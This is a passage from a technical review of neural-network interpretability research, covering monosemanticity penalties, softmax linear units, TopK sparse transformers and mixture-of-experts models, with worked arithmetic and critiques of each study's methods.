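Here $z$ is a neuron's activation on the current input, and $\bar z$ and $S^2$ are its mean and variance on earlier inputs. The score is high when the activation is far from its usual value, as they expect for a neuron that responds only to one rare feature.

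The score measures how rarely a neuron fires, though, not whether it responds to a single feature. If a neuron has the value 1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when it fires is $(1-p)/p$. At $p = 1\%$ the score is 99, whether the neuron responds to one feature or to five unrelated features that each occur in 0.2% of inputs. A neuron that responds to a single feature found in half of all inputs scores only 1.

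When a neuron scored highest in its layer, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with its mean so that later layers could not use it. Simply substituting the mean can backfire. Suppose a neuron's activation is 7 and later layers receive 1 instead. If the true value was useful, training pushes the received value up, which may raise the neuron's own activation to 8. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the activation's sign, then added a constant to bring the received value to 1. With the sign reversed, pushing the received value up lowers the neuron's activation to 6.

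The gains were small. The language model BERT's average score on a set of language-understanding tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after tuning. Over two-fifths of the tuned gain came from one test of grammatical judgement. Three image models gained between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points after tuning. A rainfall-forecasting model's errors fell by 0.5% on one measure and 3.8% on another. Wang and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant.

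It is less clear that a fall in monosemanticity caused the gains. In the largest image model, one training step with the reversed method lowered the monosemanticity score by 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute the tiny change to a low learning rate. One of the naive methods raised the score by 0.044%, yet the model performed exactly as well with it as with the untuned reversed method. The two methods also tied on the middle-sized image model, where both did slightly better than ordinary training. Perhaps training without its most extreme activations helps a network a little, whether or not its neurons become less monosemantic. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, works on a similar principle.

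The follow-up paper *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on neurons that an independent method had matched to single features, such as a programming language. These neurons scored much higher on their own feature than randomly chosen neurons did on their highest-scoring one. This supports the score but does not show that it can distinguish a neuron with one rare feature from a neuron with several.

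The follow-up also added the penalty to the loss while training Pythia models from scratch, at 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The penalty applied to the highest-scoring 2% of neurons in two middle layers. After a tenth of the usual training steps, the penalised models were about 2% more accurate, in relative terms, than ordinary ones on average across three question-answering tests. On one of these, ARC-Challenge, every model scored between 17% and 25%, roughly what guessing among four answers would achieve, so differences there mean little. At 410 million parameters, dropout did equally well when the models saw no worked examples. At 2.8 billion, the penalised model did better on science questions, scoring 81.5% without examples, compared with 79.1% for the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues say their work still needs fuller validation, including complete training runs.

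### Encouraging monosemantic neurons

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reject the claim that larger models are less monosemantic. They used an older estimate, which multiplies the size of a neuron's incoming weights by its bias. By this measure, GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters were more monosemantic than one with 355 million. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, was less monosemantic than all three. The follow-up by Wang and colleagues found a steady decline within the Pythia family, but it used their own score. The trend therefore depends on both the measure and the models.

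Yan and colleagues then took the opposite approach to training. They began with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. DPO seemed to increase monosemanticity, so they added a penalty to increase it further. They measured monosemanticity by decorrelation, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's activations on different inputs. Decorrelation is high when different texts produce very different activations.

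With the penalty, the share of responses that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable on a toxicity test rose from 44% to 56% for the base version of Llama 2, and from 30% to 43% for the chat version. For Llama 3 it rose from 56% to 57%, while an ordinary penalty on total activation reached 58%. GPT-3.5 also marked down excessive hedging, so these figures partly reflect answering style.

Decorrelation does not measure what a single neuron responds to. Yan and colleagues justify the measure with a linear model in which uncorrelated activations correspond to perpendicular feature directions. But neurons can still be polysemantic when the features are perpendicular, as in the earlier example of two features at 45 degrees to their neurons. Rotating the activations to line the features up with the neurons would leave the decorrelation score unchanged. The results suggest that more varied activations help a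 model learn from preferences without overfitting, but they are weak evidence about monosemantic neurons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested how well image features hold up when many training labels are wrong. They trained a ResNet18 without labels, then trained a simple classifier on its final features. One variant forced these features to be non-negative, which made most of them zero on any one image. With clean labels from 100 ImageNet classes, the ordinary features gave 66.8% accuracy and the non-negative ones 66.7%. With 90% of the training labels wrong, the ordinary features gave 34.4% and the non-negative ones 48.1%. On CIFAR-100, the non-negative features were 1.7 percentage points less accurate with clean labels and 9.2 points more accurate with 90% of the labels wrong.

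These are large differences, but Zhang and colleagues score monosemanticity by the share of a neuron's activating images that belong to its most common class. The fur neuron would score 25% and the neuron for cats and trucks 50%, so this measure has the same flaw as the class-selectivity index. The results still show that a network can avoid the harm Leavitt and Morcos found. Under a different constraint, it can have final features closely tied to classes and lose little accuracy on clean data. Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity reward also hadn't made their networks sparse, since most units were still active on at least 80% of images with a moderate reward.

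Zhang and colleagues also adapted the toy model of superposition to classification, with 40 features in 20 dimensions. The packed features did better without noise because they covered more of the input, but the separate features did better with heavy noise. In a simplified case with two features, they prove that the separate feature distinguishes the classes better once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. This suggests that tests on clean data may understate the harm from interference. But Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that strong sparsity constraints can reduce robustness if researchers don't tune them carefully.

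Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment on a language model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with small added modules, in which a ReLU set many activations to zero. On a sentiment task, accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 92.8% for standard modules, and the model's responses scored better on a safety classifier. On an instruction-following task, the differences were slight. Zhang and colleagues report how sparse the modules were, but not whether their neurons had single meanings.

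Better measures of selectivity now exist, at least for the units of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a model's activations in terms of sparse features. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score for individual neurons and checks it against human judgement in a large study. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes another score that largely agrees with earlier ones and doesn't rely on an external model. A fairer test of whether making neurons selective reduces capability would reward high scores on a measure like these while training a language model, then widen the network to see whether it recovers any lost accuracy.

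## Softmax linear units

In June 2022, before any of the language-model experiments just described, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried a less direct way to get monosemantic neurons. They kept the same loss but changed the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation, so that a feature spread over several neurons would be weakened. *Softmax Linear Units*, by Elhage and colleagues, describes the resulting models, the largest of which had about 50 billion parameters. The abstract claims "little to no cost" in performance but warns that the change may have hidden some features while making others easier to read.

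### A function that favours single neurons

Many transformers of the time used a function called GeLU, which is approximately

$$\mathrm{GeLU}(x) \approx x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x).$$

The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 for very negative numbers to 1 for very positive ones. GeLU therefore passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. Each neuron's activation depends only on its own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

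$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The softmax gives each neuron a positive fraction, and the fractions add up to 1, so neurons with large inputs leave very little for the rest.

Suppose a layer has four neurons with inputs $(4, 1, 4, 1)$. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ about 2.7, the four exponentials sum to 114.6. Each neuron with an input of 4 gets a fraction of 0.476, and each with an input of 1 gets 0.024. Multiplying each input by its fraction gives activations of $(1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02)$, which the paper rounds to $(2, 0, 2, 0)$. The ratio of the large values to the small ones rises from 4 in the inputs to about 80 in the activations.

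With inputs of $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, the first neuron's softmax fraction is 0.948 and its activation is 3.79, so the feature keeps almost all its strength. If the feature is spread equally over two neurons, inputs of $(2.83, 2.83, 0, 0)$ have the same overall length, but the two activations are only 1.34 each. Their combined length is 1.89, about half the activation in the first case. GeLU would let both versions through at nearly full strength.

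This favors aligning features with neurons even when the network has enough neurons for every feature. In the earlier example of two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to two neurons, an ordinary network gains little from rotating the features to match the neurons, while a SoLU network roughly doubles their strength by doing so. Some polysemanticity might therefore disappear without reducing performance, because it came only from the orientation of the features. But where features share neurons because there are too few for each to have its own, SoLU should reduce performance.

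SoLU can shrink activations much more in a full-sized layer than in the four-neuron examples. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), a later attempt to describe neurons automatically, used a SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If one of those neurons has an input of 4 and all the others have 0, its fraction is 54.6 out of 3,126, and its activation is 0.07. Unless the other inputs were negative, its input would have to exceed 8 for its activation to be at least half its input. The overall scale of a SoLU layer's output can therefore vary greatly from one input to the next.

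### The penalty and its repair

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret but substantially reduced performance. The models performed about as well as standard models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, which eliminated the gap.

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that transformers already use elsewhere. It subtracts the average of a layer's activations from each one and divides by their standard deviation. (It then applies a learned scale and shift to each neuron, ignored here.) If the activations are $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the result is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. If they are $(4, 4, 0, 0)$, both are 2, and the result is the same. So when SoLU shrinks an entire pattern of activations, LayerNorm restores it to full size.

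The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels out:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \cdot e^{x}).$$

The repaired model would therefore behave identically if each neuron multiplied its input by the exponential of that input before the LayerNorm. The softmax denominator affects only the activations measured before the LayerNorm, which is where Elhage and colleagues looked. Large inputs still count for far more than small ones because $x \cdot e^x$ grows steeply, and this may still favor representing important features with single neurons.

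To compare performance, the researchers trained pairs of models with 1 to 64 layers, or roughly 10 million to 50 billion parameters. They scored each SoLU model by how large a standard model would be expected to need to be to match its loss. A score of 2 would mean that the standard model had to be twice as large. All the SoLU models with the extra LayerNorm scored between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest scored 1.01. Total losses were between 1.6 and 3, and in most cases the gap was at most 0.01, which is a difference of about 1% in the typical probability given to the correct token.

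The models also did about equally well on most of seven sets of test questions. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic, and the standard ones were better on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. Elhage and colleagues had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so if anything the comparison probably favoured the standard models.

Models with similar losses can still have different internal representations. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear connection between them. The models had three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. Feeding SoLU representations into GeLU layers raised the loss more than feeding GeLU representations into SoLU layers. They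 suggest that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers in a way that ordinary tests don't reveal.

The control experiments allow another explanation. Joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GeLU model to itself, which suggests that GeLU layers are harder to connect to in general. Both mixed combinations did worse than the GeLU model joined to itself, so the two models' representations probably differ, but it is less certain that the SoLU representations contain less information.

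### Judging neurons by their strongest examples

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues compared standard and SoLU models at five sizes, drawing 60 neurons at random from each model. Some of the researchers then evaluated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 passages containing tokens on which it fired strongly, with darker highlighting for higher activations. The evaluator had one or two minutes to look for a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

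In the models with 1 to 40 layers, evaluators found such a rule for about 35% of the standard neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons. The gap was similar at all four sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons in samples of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

The researchers did not know why the gain shrank. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. Alternatively, something about very deep models, or how they train, could weaken the effect of SoLU. If the first explanation is right, the features are still separate and only the test has failed. But more sophisticated concepts should also make neurons in the standard models harder to recognise, and the share of interpretable neurons in those models barely fell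 at 64 layers.

Some of the gain may also have come from the LayerNorm. The researchers trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two. They evaluated only 60 neurons from this model, so the standard error is about six percentage points, and they couldn't determine precisely how much each change contributed.

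Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models more freely and found many neurons with an apparently clear role. In a one-layer model, one neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Only a final readout follows the neurons in such a model, so the researchers could calculate this neuron's effect on the output directly. It made random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. In larger models, separate early neurons fired on the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, and a middle-layer neuron fired on numbers only when they counted people. The researchers had made almost no progress with early MLP neurons in standard models, so SoLU helped them in practice.

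The scoring method has a serious weakness because it considers only a neuron's 20 strongest examples. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for one feature and 5 for each of four others. If the first feature is reasonably common, all 20 examples will contain it, and the neuron will look monosemantic. SoLU makes this more likely because it widens the gap between strong and weak activations, so it could raise the score without removing any of the neuron's other responses.

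In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues said they had become more pessimistic about the method. They had hoped that neurons with a single meaning at high activations would usually have a single meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make neurons appear to have a single meaning at their strongest activations. They concluded that the method was probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

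Bricken and colleagues, a later team at Anthropic, instead judged neurons over their whole range, taking examples from each of 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation. The median neuron in an ordinary one-layer model scored zero because the evaluator could not suggest what it represented. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 35%, since a median neuron would have failed the first test too. The same work illustrates the problem better with a unit of a sparse autoencoder that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens when the unit's activation was above 5, but only 25% when it was barely active. A test based on the strongest examples would have missed this change.

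One of the three evaluators in the SoLU study apparently paid more attention to weak activations than the others did. This evaluator judged about 20% of the standard neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% and 60% for the other two. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a stricter definition of "interpretable" might show a larger benefit from SoLU. But the evaluators saw activations after SoLU had shrunk the weak ones and before the LayerNorm. A strict evaluator would therefore find less to object to in the SoLU neurons, even if the weak activations still mattered to the model.

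### Features hidden in small activations

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the weak activations did matter. They thought a SoLU model might contain two tiers of features. Some features line up with neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is active. SoLU shrinks the spread-out features, but LayerNorm then scales them up again, in effect "smuggling" them through.

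Another four-neuron layer shows how this could work. Suppose a spread-out feature gives the second and third neurons an input of 1. If no other feature is present, the inputs are $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ and the SoLU activations are $(0, 0.37, 0.37, 0)$. LayerNorm turns these into $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$, which puts the feature's two neurons 2 units above the fourth. If a feature on the first neuron is also present, so that the inputs are $(4, 1, 1, 0)$, the output after LayerNorm is about $(1.73, -0.57, -0.57, -0.60)$. The spread-out feature almost disappears, because its neurons are now only 0.03 above the fourth. Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm would see small numbers on those two neurons in both cases and might dismiss them as noise.

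The researchers looked for signs of this by comparing examples from before and after the LayerNorm at a range of activation levels. When a neuron seemed to have a clear meaning, the examples from after the LayerNorm were less likely to fit it, especially at low activations. One researcher checked one neuron more carefully. It responded to "left" and "right", mostly as descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description and found that unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, again at low activations. Elhage and colleagues describe the check as informal and unblinded, but they thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact of bias.

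A small follow-up did not find the hidden features. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) searched a one-layer SoLU model for neurons with low activations before the LayerNorm but a large effect on the loss when ablated after it. No group of such neurons stood out. They also looked for positions in the text where the MLP layer mattered although no single neuron was especially active, and found that LayerNorm did not amplify those positions more than others. They wrote the report quickly at a hackathon, warn that it may contain errors, and regard the question as unresolved.

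The search for individual neurons was also a poor test of the hypothesis. If a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, ablating any one of them should make little difference, so few single neurons would stand out even if the hypothesis were true. A more informative test would ablate all the weak activations together, after the LayerNorm, and compare the rise in loss with the rise caused by an equally large random disturbance. A sharp rise from the ablation would show that the model relied on the weak activations. Elhage and colleagues' check of the "left" and "right" neuron shows only that unrelated activity was present, not that the model relied on it.

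### Explaining the lost performance

Performance fell when SoLU discouraged features from sharing neurons, and it recovered when the LayerNorm apparently allowed them to share again. Elhage and colleagues call this the first real evidence, "albeit circumstantial", for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemanticity. The result fits the view that integration saves resources. If SoLU alone makes a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, then enlarging the model could make up the loss, though it would need roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters to match a standard one.

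The larger penalty for larger models would support the stronger view, that capability requires integration, only if enlarging a SoLU model eventually stopped helping. Suppose that a SoLU model with 10 billion parameters performs like a standard model with 7 billion, and a SoLU model with 40 billion performs like a standard model with 20 billion. The penalty has grown from 30% to 50%, but the larger SoLU model is still far more capable than the smaller one and outperforms the standard model with 10 billion parameters. We can't determine from a range of 30–50% in preliminary experiments whether the gains would continue at larger sizes.

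The penalty may also have had little to do with features. Elhage and colleagues first added the LayerNorm because they thought SoLU might be producing activations at an awkward scale, which makes training harder. The next table of weights could compensate if every activation were too small by the same factor, but with SoLU the factor changes from one input to the next. LayerNorm fixes this problem, but it also lets spread-out features through, so the recovery in performance doesn't show how much each effect contributed. Elhage and colleagues now attribute at least part of the recovery to the spread-out features.

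The repaired models offer some support for the idea that polysemanticity is partly a by-product of training. They matched the performance of standard models of the same size, and more of their neurons seemed to have a clear meaning. But the main evidence for clearer neurons is the blinded study, and its authors no longer trust its method for this purpose. About 40% of the SoLU neurons failed even that lenient test. SoLU may well have made more neurons clear without hurting performance, but nobody knows how many more.

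The experiment provides less evidence about whether a large enough network would keep all its features apart. Elhage and colleagues found that a single neuron in a small model sometimes corresponded to several in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal text split into neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. Larger models apparently use some of their extra neurons to draw finer distinctions rather than to separate the features they already had. A shortage of neurons could then persist at every practical size, and large models could remain polysemantic even if none of their features needed to share neurons in order to function.

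## Networks in which few neurons or experts are active

SoLU shrinks weak activations without fully removing them, so a later rescaling step can bring them back. A stricter rule keeps the few strongest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so rescaling cannot restore them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models under this rule. They varied the number of active neurons separately from the total number, so readers can check whether extra size makes up for sparsity.

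### The exchange rate between width and sparsity

The models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Each MLP layer has $256M$ neurons, where $M$ is the width multiplier, and computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and replaces the others with zero. With $K = 2$, activations of $(0, 3.1, 0.4, 2.2, 0.9)$ become $(0, 3.1, 0, 2.2, 0)$. The layer's output is a sum of at most $K$ vectors, one for each neuron with a nonzero activation. TopK selects neurons separately for each token, so different tokens can use different neurons.

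Korznikov and colleagues trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They combined seven widths, from $M = 1$ to $M = 64$, with five settings for $K$ (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit), which made 35 models. Loss fell when they added neurons and when they let more of them be active. They summarised the results with a formula:

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}.$$

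The main model has $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, so each layer has 8,192 neurons and uses eight of them per token. The formula gives a loss of $1.696 \times 0.877 \times 0.969$, or about 1.44, and the measured loss was 1.466.

The formula also gives an exchange rate. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015}$, an increase of about 3%. To cancel this, the width has to grow by a factor $r$ for which $r^{0.038} = 8^{0.015}$, so

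$$r = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3.$$

The exponents are uncertain, and taking both at the ends of their 95% intervals gives anything from 1.9 to 3.0.

That rate applies between two models that are both already sparse. The dense model with the same loss as the main sparse model has $M = 4$, so going from no limit to eight active neurons required eight times the width. Most of that factor came from going from no limit to 64 active neurons. By the formula, a model with 64 active neurons would need a width of about $M = 14$ to reach this loss, which is 3.5 times the dense model's width.

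This fits the view that integration saves resources, but it is unclear how far extra width can make up for sparsity. The formula has no floor, so it implies that a wide enough network would predict stories perfectly, which can't be right. Even inside the grid, the sparsest models don't seem to match the widest dense ones. The formula gives 1.40 for $M = 64$ and $K = 8$, about the same as for $M = 32$ and $K = 64$. A dense model with $M = 32$ should do better.

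Part of the problem is dead neurons, which almost never fire. They made up 3.5% of the main model but 22.9% of the model with $M = 64$ and $K = 8$, even though Korznikov and colleagues reset nearly inactive neurons every 1,000 training steps. Dead neurons add to a model's nominal width but contribute almost nothing to its output, so a better training method might improve performance at the same size. All 35 models also started from the same random seed, so how much the losses vary between runs is unknown.

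### Clearer neurons and small circuits

To score how interpretable the neurons were, Korznikov and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and describe what they had in common. The model then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the average score over 100 neurons from each model.

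| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Width alone seems to help a little, and sparsity at the same width helps far more. Chance is 0.5 on this scale, so the sparse model's lead over the dense model with equal loss is larger than it looks, at 0.37 above chance compared with 0.11. The comparison includes no narrow sparse model, so it can't show whether sparsity would work without the extra neurons. Bricken and colleagues still found polysemantic neurons when only one could be active at a time, which suggests that it wouldn't. Children's stories probably also contain fewer features than ordinary text, so 8,192 neurons can represent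 a larger share of them.

The test passages over-represent strong activations, which is a milder form of the problem with the SoLU study. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also examined 20 random neurons at high, middling and low activations, and reported a specific concept for each neuron. Some of these concepts are less clear at lower activations. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but at a tenth of its peak it also fires on words like "that" and "it" when no surprise follows.

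The same models have small circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this prediction and added them one by one, with all other neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons were enough to recover 96% of the original probability. Removing those eleven from the intact model cut the probability to a fifth, while removing eleven random ones hardly changed it. In the first layers, some of these neurons respond to particular words and others to a hungry character. Neurons in later layers promote verbs, including "eat". Setting a hunger neuron to a large negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

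The circuit's 11 neurons should be compared with the roughly 400 that could take part at most, rather than with all 40,960, because only eight neurons per layer are active for each token and there are about ten tokens. The attention heads also stayed on throughout, so the circuit covers only the MLP half of the computation. Korznikov and colleagues call the recovered share of the probability "faithfulness", but this measure compares only the results, and the term means more than that in this report.

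They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Of the 16 prompts, 15 reached 95% of the original probability within 50 neurons, with a median of 12 and a range of 3 to 49. These were all easy predictions, to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.8.

Some of the circuits were sufficient but not necessary. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons recovered 96% of the probability of "mirror", but the model kept 90% of that probability when those three were removed, and 62% when a circuit of twenty was removed. Apparently several groups of neurons can each produce the word. This redundancy makes ablation results harder to interpret, but it is almost the opposite of integration in the strong sense, because each group can work without the others.

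### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also deliberately produced the kind of compression that the superposition hypothesis describes. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to give the same outputs as their main model's 8,192-neuron middle layer when given the same inputs. The smaller layer had no limit on how many neurons could be active. Its remaining error was 0.078 on a normalised scale where zero is a perfect copy.

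They then asked which student neurons take over the work of each teacher neuron. For each teacher neuron, they averaged the activation of every student neuron over the tokens on which the teacher neuron fires, and scaled the averages to add up to one. If $m_{ij}$ is the average for student neuron $j$ when teacher neuron $i$ fires, then student neuron $j$ has a share of

$$\frac{m_{ij}}{\sum_k m_{ik}}.$$

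About 20 student neurons held 80% of each teacher neuron's total. If the work had been spread evenly, it would have taken about 820. In the other direction, a student neuron drew 80% of its total from about 150 teacher neurons. The second number nearly follows from the first, because if 8,192 teacher neurons each have links to 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron has 160 links on average.

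One student neuron mixes four teacher neurons with no evident connection: one promotes body parts after "own", another verbs after "they", a third "again" or "in" after "together", and the fourth expressions of time after "upon". In an ordinary model, researchers would call this neuron polysemantic and might wonder whether it had a function at all. Here we know that it mixes neurons that had fairly clear functions before compression.

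The blend also appears in the weights. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teacher neurons' weight vectors in proportion to their share in that neuron, then compared the result with the student neuron's own weights. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was around 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairing. The match is well above chance, but a similarity of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of a vector's squared length, so they overstate the result when they describe the student's weights as a linear combination of the teacher's.

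Teacher neurons that often fire together were represented by more similar sets of student neurons than those that rarely do, but this result is harder to interpret. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that occurred together got nearly perpendicular directions. The two results are compatible, because two features can use the same neurons and still have perpendicular directions. However, the measure itself would produce some of the similarity. If two teacher neurons usually fire on the same tokens, the student's average activations for both come from largely the same data. The figures of 20 and 150 have a related weakness, since up to seven other teacher neurons are active whenever a given one is.

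The experiment shows that a layer of mostly separable neurons can become tangled when it has to fit into an eighth of the space, while largely keeping its function. A tangled appearance is therefore weak evidence that the underlying computation has no parts. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary dense models are compressed in this way, because here the parts were already in the teacher. A dense model that learned directly from text might have found a solution that no sparse layer of reasonable size could match. That is less likely for children's stories, because the sparse model had the same loss as the dense one with $M = 4$, which also has 1,024 neurons per layer. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that models this small don't represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies, the capabilities that seem most likely to need integration.

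Knowing the true units also made it possible to test two tools for finding features in dense activations. The test showed that a tool can miss separable units that are present. A sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs the layer's output, found vectors with an average similarity of 0.465 to the true ones. A transcoder, which is trained to predict the output from the layer's input, reached 0.709.

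### Experts as coarse sparsity

TopK doesn't save as much computation as one might hope, because the layer has to compute every activation in order to find the largest. A mixture-of-experts model makes the choice beforehand. It replaces the MLP in a layer with several smaller ones, the experts, and a small router scores them for each token. Only the best-scoring few run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores:

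$$y = \sum_i g_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $g_i$ is zero for every expert that the router didn't choose. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that such a layer is mathematically the same as one very wide MLP in which whole blocks of neurons are off at a time. It is activation sparsity with a coarser grain, since all the neurons inside a chosen expert may be active.

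This design has become the main way to build very large language models, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026). One model in the paper, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses about a tenth of its 30 billion parameters on each token. Capable models evidently don't need all their parts to interact on every input. That rules out only an extreme version of the claim that capability requires integration, because a single expert can contain many millions of weights and be as integrated internally as any dense layer.

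A network with separate experts performs somewhat worse than a dense network of the same total size. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) compares dense models with an existing model, OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters, about one billion of them active. After 100 billion tokens of training, OLMoE averaged 50.2% on eight tests. Dense models that Park and colleagues trained on the same number of tokens averaged 48.4% with 1.3 billion parameters and 52.0% with 3.8 billion. OLMoE therefore did better than a dense model of roughly its active size and worse than one about half its total size, though its training recipe was different.

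Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found the same trade-off in the toy model of superposition. They split its hidden dimensions among several experts, each with its own table of weights. Features in different experts cannot interfere, so the pattern of interference is fully decomposable in Simon's sense. With 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total, dividing the dimensions among more experts reduced the number of features per dimension towards one. The dense version had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, although they suggest in the abstract that this division need not sacrifice performance. The gap in loss shrank as the number of experts grew.

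Chaudhari and colleagues also describe how to remove superposition completely, by giving every possible combination of active features its own expert. If at most five of 100 features are ever active together, that takes about 75 million experts. A router can therefore separate features in principle, but a layer that represents each combination separately loses most of the efficiency of reusable parts.

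### Whether experts have functions of their own

Herbst and colleagues compared expert models with dense ones across 12 real language models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they looked for the neuron whose activation best predicted whether the concept was present, then for the best pair, and so on up to 64 neurons. In expert models, one neuron often predicted the concept almost as well as many did, whereas a single neuron did much worse in dense models. The difference was largest in models that activate the smallest share of their experts.

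The comparison favours expert models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested an expert's neurons only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They also reported the best result from any expert in any layer. A model with dozens of experts per layer has many more chances to produce a good neuron, and some neurons will look good by luck, particularly if few test tokens reach them. To rule out total size as the explanation, they showed that OLMoE also beat a dense model with seven billion parameters, but OLMoE has both advantages in that comparison too.

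They then analysed whole experts. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from the 20 passages where it contributed most, and another model could usually recognise new examples from the description. Many experts seem to do narrow jobs. One closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes the suffixes of chemical names. For 30 experts from OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues wrote new test sentences based on the descriptions. The target expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word, and the router rarely chose it for sentences written for other experts. They call this causal evidence, but they calculated the contributions from the model's output without removing any experts. If the expert had been removed, another might have done the same work, as the neurons for "mirror" could.

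Researchers disagree about how cleanly expert models divide work among their experts. *Sparse Transformer* describes the active units in such models as still polysemantic, citing a 2026 paper by Guo and colleagues on making experts specialise better. But *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) examined about a million features from a sparse autoencoder and found that, in every layer, more than half were each dominated by a single expert. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that experts in image models affected fewer unrelated classes as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. These findings can all be true, because an expert may handle many features that no other expert handles and still pack them into shared neurons. The model would then be nearly decomposable into experts, but the features within each expert would still be entangled.

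### Experts designed for interpretability

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the inside of each expert easier to interpret. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU in each expert, so many neurons output exactly zero. Its router estimates from each expert's weights how many neurons would fire and picks the experts with the lowest estimates. They first tested it on records of chess games, where the board position gives a known set of properties to look for. One score, coverage, measures how well the best single neuron detects each property. Another measures how well the board can be reconstructed from the neurons.

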